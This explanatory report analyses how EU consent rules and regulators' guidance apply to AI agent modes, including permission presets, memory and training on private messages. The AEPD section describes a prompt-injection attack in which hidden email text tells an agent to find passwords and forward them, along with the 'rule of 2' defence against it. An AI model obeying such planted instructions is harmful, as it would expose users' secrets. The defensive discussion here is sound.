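An agent mode can change seven things, and in the EU the consent rule applies to them unevenly:

| What can change | Does the consent rule bind? |
|---|---|
| Data the agent reaches | Only if the provider relies on consent or the law demands it, as it often does for special category data |
| Actions it may take unasked | By analogy, except for some significant automated decisions about people |
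| Who reviews an action | By analogy, though a reviewing model that reads personal data needs a lawful basis |
| Questions it asks | By analogy |
| Persistence | By analogy, unless a new route involves a use of data that needs consent |
| Memory | Only if the provider relies on consent or the law demands it, for example because the service doesn't need to store the information on the user's device |
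| Training | If the provider relies on consent rather than legitimate interests, or the law demands it |

The rule applies most strongly to data uses beyond the user's task. If a provider asks for consent to train on an agent's sessions, it can't make the agent mode conditional on that consent, because the agent can do its work without the training. The two changes in Claude Code's auto mode mainly concern authorization. A provider could follow the idea behind the consent rule by describing and offering them separately, but the GDPR's conditions for consent don't require this.

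## What have data protection authorities said about agents?

Data protection authorities in Spain, the United Kingdom and Ireland published advice or statements about AI agents in 2026. These documents are not law, and an authority can fine a company for breaking data protection law but not for ignoring its advice. They matter mainly as signs of how each authority will apply the law.

### An agent is not a purpose

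Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide for organizations that process personal data with agents. The guide doesn't cover private use at home, and the agency calls it an introductory study.

The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, never as a purpose in itself. If an organization replaces the employee who books its travel with an agent that queries the same services with the same data, the processing hasn't changed and the organization needs no new lawful basis. But an agent often adds something, such as an outside company that supplies the language model, a memory, or access to a folder of other people's details. Any additional processing needs its own lawful basis. The organization also has to tell people about new recipients,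 and about any new purpose before processing data for it.

By this reasoning, turning on Claude Code's auto mode may not change the purpose of the work, whereas training on the sessions would add a new one. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of a supplier using data for purposes unrelated to its customer's, though it accepts that such use can be lawful.

In a January 2026 report on how agents may develop, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the risk that organizations will define their purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. The ICO considers an agent without a clear purpose to be poorly implemented. It describes the report as its "early thoughts", so the report carries less weight than formal guidance.

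The Spanish and British positions together suggest that the provider of a general-purpose assistant must identify a purpose for each task, or at least for each kind of task.

### Access and memory

Both authorities want agents to access less data. The ICO warns about agents connected to databases that their tasks don't require. The AEPD gives the example of an organization that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Its agent could download the whole list or ask the organizer about that one person. Both methods answer the question, but the first also processes everyone else's data.

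The AEPD applies the same principle to single steps. An agent correcting the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name. It needs the name to send the email, but by then it no longer needs to analyze the text. No user would want to be asked about each step, so whoever designs or configures the agent has to set these limits.

The Spanish guide discusses memory at length and divides it into two kinds. Working memory helps the agent do its job, but it can grow into a constantly updated profile of the user. The other kind is activity logs, which let an organization reconstruct what went wrong but can also amount to surveillance of the agent's users. The AEPD recommends separating the memory for different uses, so that a password provided for one purpose isn't available for another.

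It also suggests letting users switch off lasting memory, perhaps only for risky subtasks. In a footnote, the AEPD distinguishes this from typing an instruction to disregard what the agent has stored, which may change the agent's behavior but leaves the data in place.

Eight months later, on 27 October 2026, the AEPD published *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, which gives ten pieces of advice to people who use agents themselves. The advice has no legal force over users or providers. It recommends granting the minimum access, such as permission to read but not to change or delete, and access to one folder or calendar instead of the whole account. If a service doesn't allow this, it advises users to consider whether the task is worth connecting everything. Users of the Windows preview would have faced that decision, because it offered a single choice for six personal folders.

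The AEPD also points out that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects. The assistant's controls can't delete data that an agent left with a booking site or an online shop, so the user has to ask each company to erase it.

### Which actions should wait for a person

In its guide for organizations, the AEPD recommends deciding in advance which actions need human approval. It suggests including changes to sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo, such as permanent deletions, payments and sent messages. Unusual behavior should also trigger a check, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work. The organization can also let users add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

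The guide also contains a stricter rule, the "rule of 2", which began in browser security and which Meta, among others, has adapted for agents. Without human supervision, an agent should never have all three of these properties at once:

- It processes content that nobody has vetted, such as incoming email.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It can act automatically, for example by sending a reply.

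An agent that automatically answers email has all three, and the AEPD says this configuration should not be allowed. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read. A stranger could send an email with white text on a white background telling the agent to find passwords and forward them. The organization can fix the configuration by making the agent wait for approval before it sends anything, cutting it off from sensitive information, or letting it process only content whose integrity is assured.

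An approval prompt can therefore keep an agent within the rule. Suppose an inbox agent reads messages from strangers and has access to private files, but asks before it sends a reply. If its user turns on a mode that removes the prompt, the agent has all three properties, even though it can access no more data than before. The user's agreement to the mode doesn't make an attack any less likely to work.

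Read literally, the rule wouldn't be satisfied by a classifier either, because the AEPD asks for human supervision. But the AEPD presents the rule as a simplified minimum and a starting point for analysis, so a provider could still argue that a good classifier makes up for the lack of a human supervisor.

The AEPD says that human reviewers need authority, training, information and enough time for each decision. It also warns organizations against blaming reviewers for faults in the system's design.

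In its later advice to the public, the AEPD asks a lot of users. It tells them to check the recipient, amount, date and attachment before they approve an action, since a summary may hide the important part. It also tells them not to press "approve all" just to stop the questions, and to avoid permanent authorizations ("always allow") unless these are really necessary and they understand their scope. It adds that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control, and that users may be responsible for what they let an agent do.

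This advice is sensible, but it mostly responds to consent fatigue by asking people who are already tired of consent requests to pay more attention. The guide also has recommendations for providers. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) lists the features they should offer, including permissions that a user can understand, adjustable confirmation for high-impact actions, an activity history and an immediate stop.

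### Consent to an agent's work, and consent by an agent

The Spanish guide for organizations covers consent management in less than one of its 71 pages. The AEPD says that when processing is based on consent, people should be able to give, change or withdraw it even if the agent's work involves several data sources and organizations. It suggests dividing consent by category of data, processing and recipient, possibly with lists of what the person allows and forbids.

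The GDPR divides consent by purpose, so letting people also choose which data is shared and with whom goes beyond the legal minimum. The AEPD suggests this as a measure organizations could adopt, without claiming that the law always requires it. Suppose a clinic relies on consent and uses an agent to deal with insurers. A patient could let the agent share appointment dates but not diagnoses, and could rule out one insurer altogether. Here the clinic's staff turn the agent on but the patient gives the consent, and such a split is common.

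Agents can also give consent themselves. An agent that opens a news site will probably encounter a cookie banner, and the easiest way past it may be to click Accept. The AEPD warns that an agent could, by mistake or because of an attack, give consents or enter into contracts on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service. It thinks agents shouldn't be able to give consent automatically without some control. It suggests, among other measures, using one-time tokens in place of the user's identity so that the agent's click doesn't tie the user to the website.

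Such a click probably wouldn't count as valid consent anyway, because the user never saw the request and so wasn't informed. The website would have a stronger case if the user had told the agent exactly which uses to accept and which to refuse.

The same problem arises in advertising, where companies use agents to decide what people see. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, examines this market. Its central finding is that language models and agents create no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising, though they can change how companies need to apply the existing ones. The findings will feed into a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

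The ICO expects automation to make people's choices more effective. If someone withdraws consent to advertising cookies, the systems that select, buy and place the ads should be able to pass the withdrawal along. The ICO also wants companies to have evidence of where data comes from and what it is for, instead of relying on labels or contractual promises alone.

Inferences are harder to control. Someone might ask a chatbot for running shoes that are easy on a bad knee, and an advertising system might conclude that the person has a medical condition. The ICO says companies need to understand which inferences influence the ads they show, including any that involve special category data.

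In its January report, the ICO had already listed unintended use or inference of such data as a risk of agents in general. Explicit consent is poorly suited to this risk, because a company has to ask for it beforehand and can't sensibly ask about an inference it didn't mean to make. It would do better to stop the system from making or using the inference. The report also names privacy management agents and controls for agents as promising areas for innovation.

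### Why a user can't consent for the people who write to them

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead authority under the GDPR. On 4 December 2026 it published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*. Several companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages, which they would get when users connected an agent or a similar tool to their email or messaging accounts. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, the companies committed not to do this. The DPC says that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR".

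The Data Protection Commission doesn't discuss consent in the statement, but it says that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know about the agent. That largely explains why a better consent screen wouldn't have saved the companies' plans.

Suppose Marta emails Ben that she can't come to dinner because her brother is recovering from an operation. Ben has connected his mailbox to an agent and ticked a separate, clearly worded box that lets the provider train on his messages. The email contains data about Marta and her brother as well as Ben. Under the GDPR, consent is the agreement of the person the data is about, so Ben's tick covers only his own data. Nobody has told Marta who the provider is or what it will do with her email. She has done nothing to indicate agreement, and she can't withdraw consent to processing she doesn't know about. If the provider had to prove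 that she agreed, it would have only a record of Ben's click.

More granularity wouldn't help. Even if the provider split the request into ten boxes, one for each purpose, it would learn more about Ben's wishes but still nothing about Marta's.

A parent can consent for a young child who uses an online service, and adults can appoint someone to act for them. But Marta didn't appoint Ben by sending him an email. She accepted that he would read it, and perhaps that he would tell his partner why she wasn't coming, but that doesn't allow him to make agreements about her data with an AI company.

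The provider's contract with Ben doesn't cover Marta's data either, because contractual necessity applies only to a contract with the person whose data is being processed. In most cases that leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis, and the provider would have to weigh its interests against hers.

For an ordinary task, the provider may well pass that test. Ben has a good reason to want help with his mail. Marta presumably knows that email services already scan messages for spam and index them for search, so an agent that reads her message to update the dinner reservation is close to what she would expect.

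Training is much harder to defend because it mainly benefits the provider and Marta would hardly expect it. The AEPD warns users that data a company has used to develop a model may be difficult to remove later. The Council's proposed amendment on AI development would keep this weighing of interests, so it wouldn't automatically revive the companies' plans.

Processing the information about the brother's operation is a problem even if the provider doesn't train on it. Legitimate interests don't lift the ban on processing health data, and the brother hasn't given explicit consent or made the information public. Ben himself faces little legal risk, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. But it does apply to companies that provide the means for those activities, so the provider can't rely on Ben's exemption. The provider might argue that it only follows Ben's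 instructions when its agent reads the message, but it couldn't argue that about training, which serves the provider's own purposes.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, similarly tells users in its guide that authorizing an agent doesn't entitle them to do whatever they like with other people's information. Before connecting a mailbox or a photo library, it says, users should consider who else is in it and limit the agent's access if they can. It also says they shouldn't use an agent to collect or deduce sensitive facts about others. Hennis reports that the guide tells people not to connect their work email to a personal AI account.

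### What the Irish commitments cover

The commitments cover only training, so an agent may still read private messages, remember them and act on them, although the Data Protection Commission says it will keep assessing other data protection issues with agents. Its position on special category data is less absolute than its position on private messages, as companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have committed not to train on it at all, and talks on this and other issues continue.

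The DPC names no companies and doesn't publish the text of their commitments. An outsider can't tell, for example, whether a private message that Ben pastes into a chat window still counts as a private communication.

It is also unclear how firmly the commitments bind the companies. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision work as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence products before they process any data. The December statement doesn't show whether the commitments came from such engagement. Unlike a formal decision, it contains no detailed legal reasoning that a court could review. But the Commission says it will work to make sure that the companies keep their commitments, and it threatens further regulatory action where necessary. Since it regards the training as unlawful in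 any case, a company that broke its commitments would also risk an ordinary GDPR investigation.

The Data Protection Commission ends the statement by reminding individuals of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraging them to look up each company's opt-out mechanism. This advice is useful to Ben, but Marta would first have to find out which assistants her friends use, then object to companies with which she may not have an account.

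### Finer choices or limits on the provider

The authorities combine two kinds of protection. Some measures give people more choices, while others restrict the organization whatever a user agrees to.

| Document | More choices for people | Limits on the organization |
|---|---|---|
| AEPD, guide for organizations | Consent by type of data, processing and recipient; users' own approval limits | Rule of 2; separate memory for separate uses |
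| AEPD, advice to users | Minimum access; confirmation of important actions | None that bind, only features that providers should offer |
| ICO, January report | Controls for agents as an area for innovation | Clear purposes; no access beyond what the task needs |
| ICO, advertising report | Consent and withdrawal that carry through the advertising chain | Accountability for what automated systems do |
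| Data Protection Commission | Opt-out from training | No training on private messages |

The Spanish guide for organizations divides choices most finely, and the Irish statement relies most on a fixed limit, because they address different problems. The Spanish guide deals with cases like a clinic that can ask its patients which insurers may see their data. The Irish statement deals with everyone who has ever written to a provider's users, and no provider can ask all of them.

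The AEPD comes closest to treating an agent's behavior as separate from its access to data. Its guide for organizations recommends capping the number of steps an agent may take and automatically stopping endless loops, both of which limit persistence. It also recommends handing control to a person when the situation is risky or uncertain, which is close to asking a clarifying question.

In its advice to the public, the AEPD tells users to say when the agent must stop and ask them. It adds that writing limits into an instruction guides the agent but doesn't replace permissions and confirmations. The same difference exists in Claude Code between typing "don't push" and writing a permission rule that forbids it.

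The AEPD presents all of this as safety engineering or good practice, not as a choice that needs its own consent. A user could follow all its advice on access and confirmations and still turn on auto mode without realizing that the agent will ask fewer questions.

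## What have courts and regulators required in cases of bundled consent?

Courts and regulators have issued several decisions about bundled consent since the GDPR took effect, and unlike regulators' advice about agents, these decisions are binding. The best-known concern an Android phone, an online lottery, a mobile contract, a social network and a dating app. None involved an agent mode, but they settle a good deal about how much consent a company may infer from one click.

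### Google's account setup

In September 2018, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, examined the steps a new Android user took to create a Google account. It was following up complaints from noyb and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group with a mandate from 10,000 people, according to the EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019).

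The user first saw a page of privacy rules and terms of use. To create the account, they had to tick two boxes, one accepting Google's terms and the other accepting that Google would use their information as described on the page and in Google's privacy policy. A "More options" link led to separate settings, where the box for personalized ads was already ticked. If the user ignored the link, Google showed a pop-up saying that the account included personalized recommendations and ads, and asked them to confirm.

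In January 2019, the CNIL fined Google 50 million euros (CNIL, 2019). A few clicks had covered every purpose for which Google relied on consent, from personalized ads to speech recognition. The CNIL found that because users accepted all the processing "en bloc", their consent to personalized ads wasn't specific, and that a pre-ticked box couldn't show clear agreement. It also found that the consent wasn't informed, because Google's processing involved at least twenty services and the section on ads gave users no way to find out which ones were used for advertising.

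Google objected that the CNIL had accepted an "accept all" button in another case two months earlier. The CNIL answered that such a button is acceptable if the user first sees each purpose separately, with an unticked choice for each, and doesn't have to click something like "More options" to get there. The screen may then offer to accept or refuse everything. A provider could present an agent preset the same way, by listing each setting it changes, with a switch for each, above the button that turns them all on.

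Google appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. If the court had doubts, Google wanted it to ask the EU's top court whether one click could cover all purposes as long as separate choices were available on a second page. The Council of State (2020) rejected the appeal and upheld the fine without referring the question. Users had needed five actions to find all the relevant information about personalized ads, and the link explaining how long Google kept data was on the 68th page of a document. Because the information was inadequate on both pages and the box was pre-ticked, the consent was invalid whether or not the GDPR required a separate choice for advertising.

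The Google case is weaker authority for granular consent than its reputation suggests. The CNIL required a separate choice for each purpose. The Council of State agreed that accepting a service's general terms isn't specific consent, but it upheld the fine without deciding whether advertising needed its own question. It also held that the CNIL didn't have to tell Google how to fix the screens.

### A lottery and a mobile contract

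The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the cases themselves. Courts throughout the EU must follow its interpretation, so its judgments matter more than a decision by a single national authority.

The facts of the CJEU's *Planet49* (2019) go back to an online lottery that a German gaming company ran in 2013. Entrants typed in their name and address above two boxes:

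- The sponsor box, which was unticked, allowed other companies to advertise to the entrant by post, phone, email or text message. Nobody could enter without ticking it.
- The cookie box, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to track the entrant's browsing on advertising partners' websites.

A federation of German consumer organizations sued for an injunction, so no fine was at stake. An appeal court in Frankfurt accepted the pre-ticked cookie box because users would realize that they could untick it. The CJEU disagreed because, if someone leaves a tick in place, nobody can tell whether they agreed, read the text, or even noticed the box. The court added that people must be able to find out how long the cookies last and whether other companies can access them.

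Planet49 also argued that entrants had consented by pressing the button to take part. The CJEU rejected this too, because consent must relate to the particular processing and a company can't infer it from a person's wish for something else. This is probably the most useful point in the cases for understanding agent modes. Someone who clicks Start Task in Chrome wants Gemini to do the task, so if Google needed consent for some further use of the data, it couldn't treat that click as consent.

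The CJEU didn't decide whether Planet49 could make consent to advertising a condition of entry, because the German court hadn't asked. It also didn't assess the list that went with the sponsor checkbox, which named 57 companies with an "Unsubscribe" link beside each. If an entrant didn't remove enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 itself. The list offered a very granular choice, since entrants could refuse each company separately, but probably few people would bother to do so.

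The CJEU's *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020) concerns how a company can prove that its customers consented. Orange, a mobile operator, kept copies of its Romanian customers' identity documents. Its contracts contained a clause saying that the customer had been informed of this and agreed. Sales staff ticked the box beside the clause before the customer signed the whole contract. A customer could refuse and still get a phone contract, but the contract didn't mention this, and Orange made anyone who refused sign an extra form.

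Romania's data protection authority fined Orange in March 2018 and ordered it to destroy the copies. Romanian law then capped such fines at 25,000 lei, a little over 5,000 euros. Orange replied that its staff had explained the choice and ticked the box only after the customer agreed out loud.

The CJEU held that Orange had to prove the consent, and that a signed contract doesn't prove it in any of these situations:

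- The company ticked the box before the customer signed.
- The terms could mislead the customer into thinking that they had to agree.
- The company made refusal unduly hard by demanding an extra form.

The judges left the Bucharest court to check the facts and decide the case. They said a signature alone doesn't show that the customer read and digested the clause.

If a setup assistant preselects an agent's memory and training settings and asks the user to press Finish, the provider could prove that the user pressed it. After *Orange România*, that would prove very little about whether the user consented to the settings. The same would be true if the agent offered to configure itself, ticked the boxes, and reported that everything was ready, because the company's software would have ticked the boxes for the user, as Orange's sales staff did for customers.

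### Data from outside the service

Anyone who joined Facebook had to accept general terms under which Meta collected data about them elsewhere, including on Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites, and linked it to their Facebook account. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that this abused Meta's dominant position, but it didn't fine the company. It prohibited Meta from imposing this processing on private users in Germany through its terms, or doing it without their consent, according to a court press release republished by IEU Monitoring.

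Meta sued, and the case reached the CJEU, which ruled in July 2023. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces the rulings in its summary, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*. The court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important reason to doubt that users were free to refuse, and the company has to prove that they were. *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, explains that users must be able to consent separately to the use of their data from outside Facebook. If they refuse, they must still have access to an equivalent version of the network, "if necessary, for an appropriate fee".

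The court also held that Meta could rely on its contract with users, instead of their consent, only if the processing was "objectively indispensable" to the contract. This means that Meta could not deliver the main thing the contract promised without that processing.

The court also ruled that Meta processes special category data if it collects data about a user's visits to websites that reveal, say, health or sexuality, and links the visits to the user's account. This applies whether the information is about the user or somebody else. A provider that kept a record, under the user's name, of the sensitive sites its agent visited would probably be processing special category data too.

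By the time of the CJEU judgment, Meta had introduced a new accounts center, which the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding* calls an important step toward complying with the authority's 2019 decision. Meta withdrew its German appeal in October 2024, and the 2019 decision became final.

### Consent or pay

In November 2023, Meta began letting European users choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram without ads and using them free with personalized ads. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) responded in April 2024 with Opinion 08/2024, concluding that large online platforms can't obtain valid consent in most cases if they offer only those two options. The EDPB wants platforms to consider also offering a free version with ads that need little or no personal data.

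The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data across services. In April 2025 it fined Meta 200 million euros for not offering users who refused a version that was less personalized but otherwise equivalent. The fine covered March to November 2024. Meta then added a free option that it said used less data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would give users a new choice between fully and less personalized ads.

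An AI company could easily adopt the same arrangement, with a free agent that trains on people's sessions and a paid one that doesn't. If it relied on consent for the training, it would have to show that people who couldn't or wouldn't pay were still free to refuse. A small company would have a better chance of showing this than Google or Meta, since its users can more easily go elsewhere and the Digital Markets Act doesn't apply to it.

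### When using an app is sensitive information

Grindr is a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. Between July 2018 and April 2020, it gave advertising companies data about its users, including their location, age and sex and the fact that they used Grindr, according to an AFP report in PhilSTAR Life. Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway isn't in the EU, found that users had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the app. Grindr never asked them separately about sharing their data for advertising.

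The authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021, or about 5.5 million euros according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). The council, a public consumer body, had filed the complaint in January 2020. Grindr replaced its consent screen in April 2020, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations*, but this only ended the period of the violation. Grindr challenged the fine and lost before the Privacy Appeals Board in 2023, the Oslo District Court in 2024 and the Borgarting Court of Appeal in October 2025.

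MLex's *Grindr’s Norwegian GDPR appeal fails as court upholds data disclosure fine* (2025) reports that the appeal judges confirmed that Grindr had no valid consent and that the mere fact that someone uses the app is special category data. This could affect an agent's provider even before the agent reads any messages, because the list of apps a user has connected may include a dating app, a clinic's portal or a prayer app. The provider may have to get explicit consent to hold that list, even if it needs the list to run the agent.

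### Linking Google's services

The case most similar to a settings switch comes from Italy. After the Digital Markets Act took effect, Google asked its European users whether they wanted to "link" its services, which would let it combine their data across those services. In July 2024 the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation. It suspected that the request was a misleading and aggressive commercial practice because it gave users incomplete information, which could influence whether they agreed and to how much.

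Google offered changes, and the authority accepted them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority accepted Google's commitments and closed its investigation*. It closed the case without a fine or a finding that Google had broken the law. Under the commitments, as the Italian Competition Authority (2025) describes them, Google will:

- explain more clearly what linking means for people's data
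- show how many services are involved, and which ones, including AI services such as Gemini
- explain that users can consent for some services and not others
- make clear that the vast majority of features will work the same without linking
- send a personal notice to every Italian user who has already answered, summarizing their choice and pointing them to the new information

Users worry about what they will lose if they refuse, and a vague screen leaves them to imagine the worst. The statement about features addresses that worry. An agent's provider could likewise say, for instance, that the agent will work just as well if the user refuses training on their data. The personal notice is also unusual because Google has to notify people who chose under the old wording, whereas a redesigned screen would have helped only those who hadn't answered yet.

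### Honda's cookie settings

The California Privacy Protection Agency found that Honda's cookie controls broke the state's rule of symmetrical choice (*In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc*, 2025). Honda had separate switches for advertising, functional and performance cookies, all on by default. Turning off advertising cookies took two clicks, one on the switch and one on "Confirm My Choices", while turning them back on took a single click on "Allow All".

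Honda agreed to pay $632,500. The company had demanded eight pieces of information, including a home address and phone number, from people who only wanted it to stop selling or sharing their data or to limit its use of sensitive data. That and related failings accounted for $382,500 of the total. The remaining $250,000 presumably covers both the cookie tool and Honda's failure to produce contracts with its advertising partners.

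Honda's settlement requires a "Reject All" button to match "Allow All". Honda must also have a user experience designer evaluate its privacy request forms, including by testing user behavior. Honda admitted no liability, and no court reviewed the agency's reasoning.

Honda's tool divided consent by purpose, which is what the CNIL wanted from Google. It still failed because declining took more effort than accepting. A provider that split an agent preset into ten switches could make the same mistake if "Turn on everything" took one click and declining took eleven.

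### How far do the cases carry over to agents?

In these cases, the companies mostly wanted data that their services didn't need. Facebook can show people their friends' posts without tracking them across the web, and Orange was willing to connect customers who withheld copies of their identity documents. An email agent, however, can't work without reading email. A provider will therefore often be right to say that these cases have little bearing on its agent's access to the mailbox.

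The court's test in the Meta case limits the argument. If an assistant can answer mail without the user's search history, a provider that wants the history to give more personal help would have to persuade a court that this help, rather than answering mail, was the main service it sold.

Suppose a provider in Europe sells an email agent with a preset called "Full help". One click turns on four things, and the cases treat them very differently:

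| What the click turns on | How far the cases reach |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the mailbox to answer messages | Hardly at all for the user's ordinary data, since the contract covers what the agent can't work without |
| The provider uses the mail to personalize ads | Fully. The user needs a separate, unticked choice and must be free to refuse |
| The agent sends replies without approval | Only by analogy, because this is an authorization |
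| The agent guesses when an instruction is unclear | Only by analogy, because this is a behavior setting |

The reasoning in *Planet49* doesn't depend on anything specific to cookies or advertising. Wanting one thing is poor evidence of wanting another. Someone who turns on an agent mode because they are tired of approving commands has shown that they want fewer approval prompts, but not that they want the agent to choose between two configuration files without asking which one they meant.

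A provider could object that the advertising cases involved a conflict of interest. Planet49 gained when people didn't notice the cookie box, while a nudge to ask fewer questions is meant to help users who want to walk away from a long task. The objection has some merit, because many users of auto mode would probably accept the nudge if asked, and courts have less reason to suspect a company that is trying to give people what they want. But a well-meaning company can still misjudge what a particular user wants, and a user who doesn't know about the nudge can't correct the mistake.

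The rule against making service conditional on consent applies much less well to agent modes. A company that wants consent for advertising generally has to serve people who refuse. But it would be odd to require a provider to offer a mode for unattended work that still waits for approval at every step, because waiting defeats the purpose of the mode. At most, the analogy supports letting users accept or refuse the parts that the mode can do without, which may or may not include clarifying questions.

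Regulators could also apply consumer law to agent modes directly, rather than by analogy. Italy's authority investigated Google under this law, which forbids misleading practices whether or not they involve personal data. A regulator could use it against a mode advertised as reducing prompts without disclosing that the agent will also ask fewer questions. The regulator would have to show that the omission was likely to affect an ordinary consumer's decision, and that turning on a setting is the kind of decision the law protects. An agent that handles people's private email or shopping would be a better test case than Claude Code, because many Claude Code users are professionals, whom consumer law mostly doesn't cover, and Anthropic's documentation discloses the nudge to ask fewer questions.

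## Can a change in permissions be separated from a change in behavior?

The GDPR divides consent by purpose, which doesn't help much with a preset like Claude Code's auto mode. Running commands without approval and asking fewer questions can both serve the single purpose of fixing a bug, so a rule about purposes would leave them under one switch. A designer who wants to know whether two changes need separate choices could ask three other questions:

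1. Could either change work without the other?
2. Would a reasonable user want one and refuse the other?
3. Do the two changes carry different risks?

Each question has a counterpart in privacy law. The GDPR's test is whether a service needs a particular data use, California's is what the user would expect, and China requires extra consent where its legislature sees extra risk.

Separate choices for permissions and behavior make sense when at least one change can work alone, some users would want one without the other, and the risks differ. If neither change can work alone, a second switch would do nothing, and the provider can only explain what the package contains. If nobody would want them apart, the switch is unnecessary. If the risks are the same, a user who accepts one change has already accepted the kind of harm that the other could cause.

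The weak point is the word "reasonable", because one can imagine a user for any combination. A provider would need evidence, such as complaints or the share of users who change a setting when they can.

### Reading email and training on it

An agent can read email without its provider training a model on it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes eight small prototypes that include cases of this kind. In one, a writing assistant polishes an email to the user's manager about a raise. The user deletes a sentence about treatment costs and pauses for 42 seconds on the salary line. By default, the assistant keeps the draft, a record of the editing and whatever it infers from both. If the user switches off all three kinds of storage, the polished email is the same.

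In another prototype, a patient asks about a blood pressure reading, and the conversation also feeds an analytics log, a training dataset and an advertising platform. The patient can switch off each of these separately and still get the same answer. The researchers designed these prototypes to be separable, so their work shows that separation is feasible but not how much it would cost a company to add it to an existing product.

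Some people want an AI feature without the permissions that come with it. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the American digital rights group, points out that both people who like AI features and people who find them annoying may object to training on their work. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, includes a complaint from someone who said they had just learned that an email feature required letting the provider train on all their emails. The comment doesn't prove that the product worked that way, but it shows that the person objected to the training requirement.

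The two uses also carry different risks. An agent that reads mail may send a bad reply, which the user can usually see and perhaps correct. Training on mail can leave data in a model, and the company may be unable to remove it. The answer to all three questions is yes, so the two uses need separate choices, although the people who write to the user still have no say in either.

Memory is a harder case because switching it off can make the product worse. In a third prototype, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session. An assistant that discarded the first session can't use either fact. Kochar and colleagues offer two options between full memory and none. The assistant can keep an archive that is visible to the user but not recalled in later sessions, or keep transcripts without building a profile from them. Someone who wants to look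 up an old conversation may well not want a profile.

### Fewer prompts and fewer questions

The best argument for bundling a change in permissions with a change in behavior is that an unattended agent will stall if it still stops to ask questions. Suppose a programmer turns off approval prompts at six in the evening and asks the agent to fix failing tests by morning. At ten past six, the agent asks which of two libraries to use. Nobody answers, and in the morning the tests still fail. The programmer wanted the tests fixed without having to configure permissions and behavior separately, and might reasonably blame the provider for offering a mode that couldn't get the job done.

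Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is some evidence that users benefit from auto mode, but people who choose it may differ from those who don't. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of fewer prompts from that of fewer questions, or measure whether the changes were the ones users wanted.

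GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, shows that the package can come apart. GitHub documents three options that a user can set separately:

| Option | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-all` | The agent uses any tool, file path or web address without approval | It still stops at decision points to ask what the user wants |
| `--no-ask-user` | The agent decides for itself instead of asking clarifying questions | The user's permissions |
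| `--autopilot` | The agent continues from step to step until it judges the task complete | The user's permissions, unless the user also expands them |

The combinations have sensible uses. For people who run Copilot from a script, GitHub recommends minimal permissions together with `--no-ask-user`. Nobody is there to answer questions, but that doesn't justify letting the script delete files. A programmer at the keyboard, using a disposable copy of a project, might instead approve all commands in advance but make every design decision themselves.

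Copilot also deals with the stalling problem. If someone enters autopilot without granting full permissions, they can choose to continue with limited ones. Copilot then automatically denies any action that would have needed approval and tries to continue without it. GitHub recommends enabling all permissions instead, because the denials may keep the agent from finishing.

GitHub suggests working out a detailed plan with the agent first, then switching to autopilot to carry it out. This lets the user answer questions, such as which library to use, before going home. It doesn't help with questions that only come up while the agent is working unattended, but it weakens the claim that unattended work and clarifying questions can't coexist.

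Claude Code separates the two differently. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a setting called Proactive, in which the agent starts work at once and makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions. The permission mode doesn't change, so a user in Manual mode sees the same approval prompts as before. A user who trusts the agent's guesses can therefore let it make them and still see every command. A user who wants auto mode's lighter approvals but still wants the agent to ask questions can write a prompt that explicitly relies on those questions, which takes more effort than picking a style from a menu.

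The risks differ as well. Removing an approval prompt takes away a chance to stop a harmful command. If the agent is also discouraged from asking questions, it is more likely to do the wrong thing without running any dangerous commands, for example by editing the wrong configuration file. GitHub warns that autopilot may struggle with vague instructions and produce changes that need further work before the user can use them.

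So approvals and clarifying questions pass the test for separate choices. The argument about stalling shows only that neither is useful while the user is away. A provider could offer a preset for unattended work and keep the separate settings available to people who stay at their desks.

Other pairs can share a switch, such as moving on to the next step automatically and retrying after a failure. An agent could do the first and still stop after any failed command, but few users would ask for that, and running the same test again adds little risk. Trying a different route after a failure should have its own switch, because the new route may involve another website or company.

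### Autopilot in two menus

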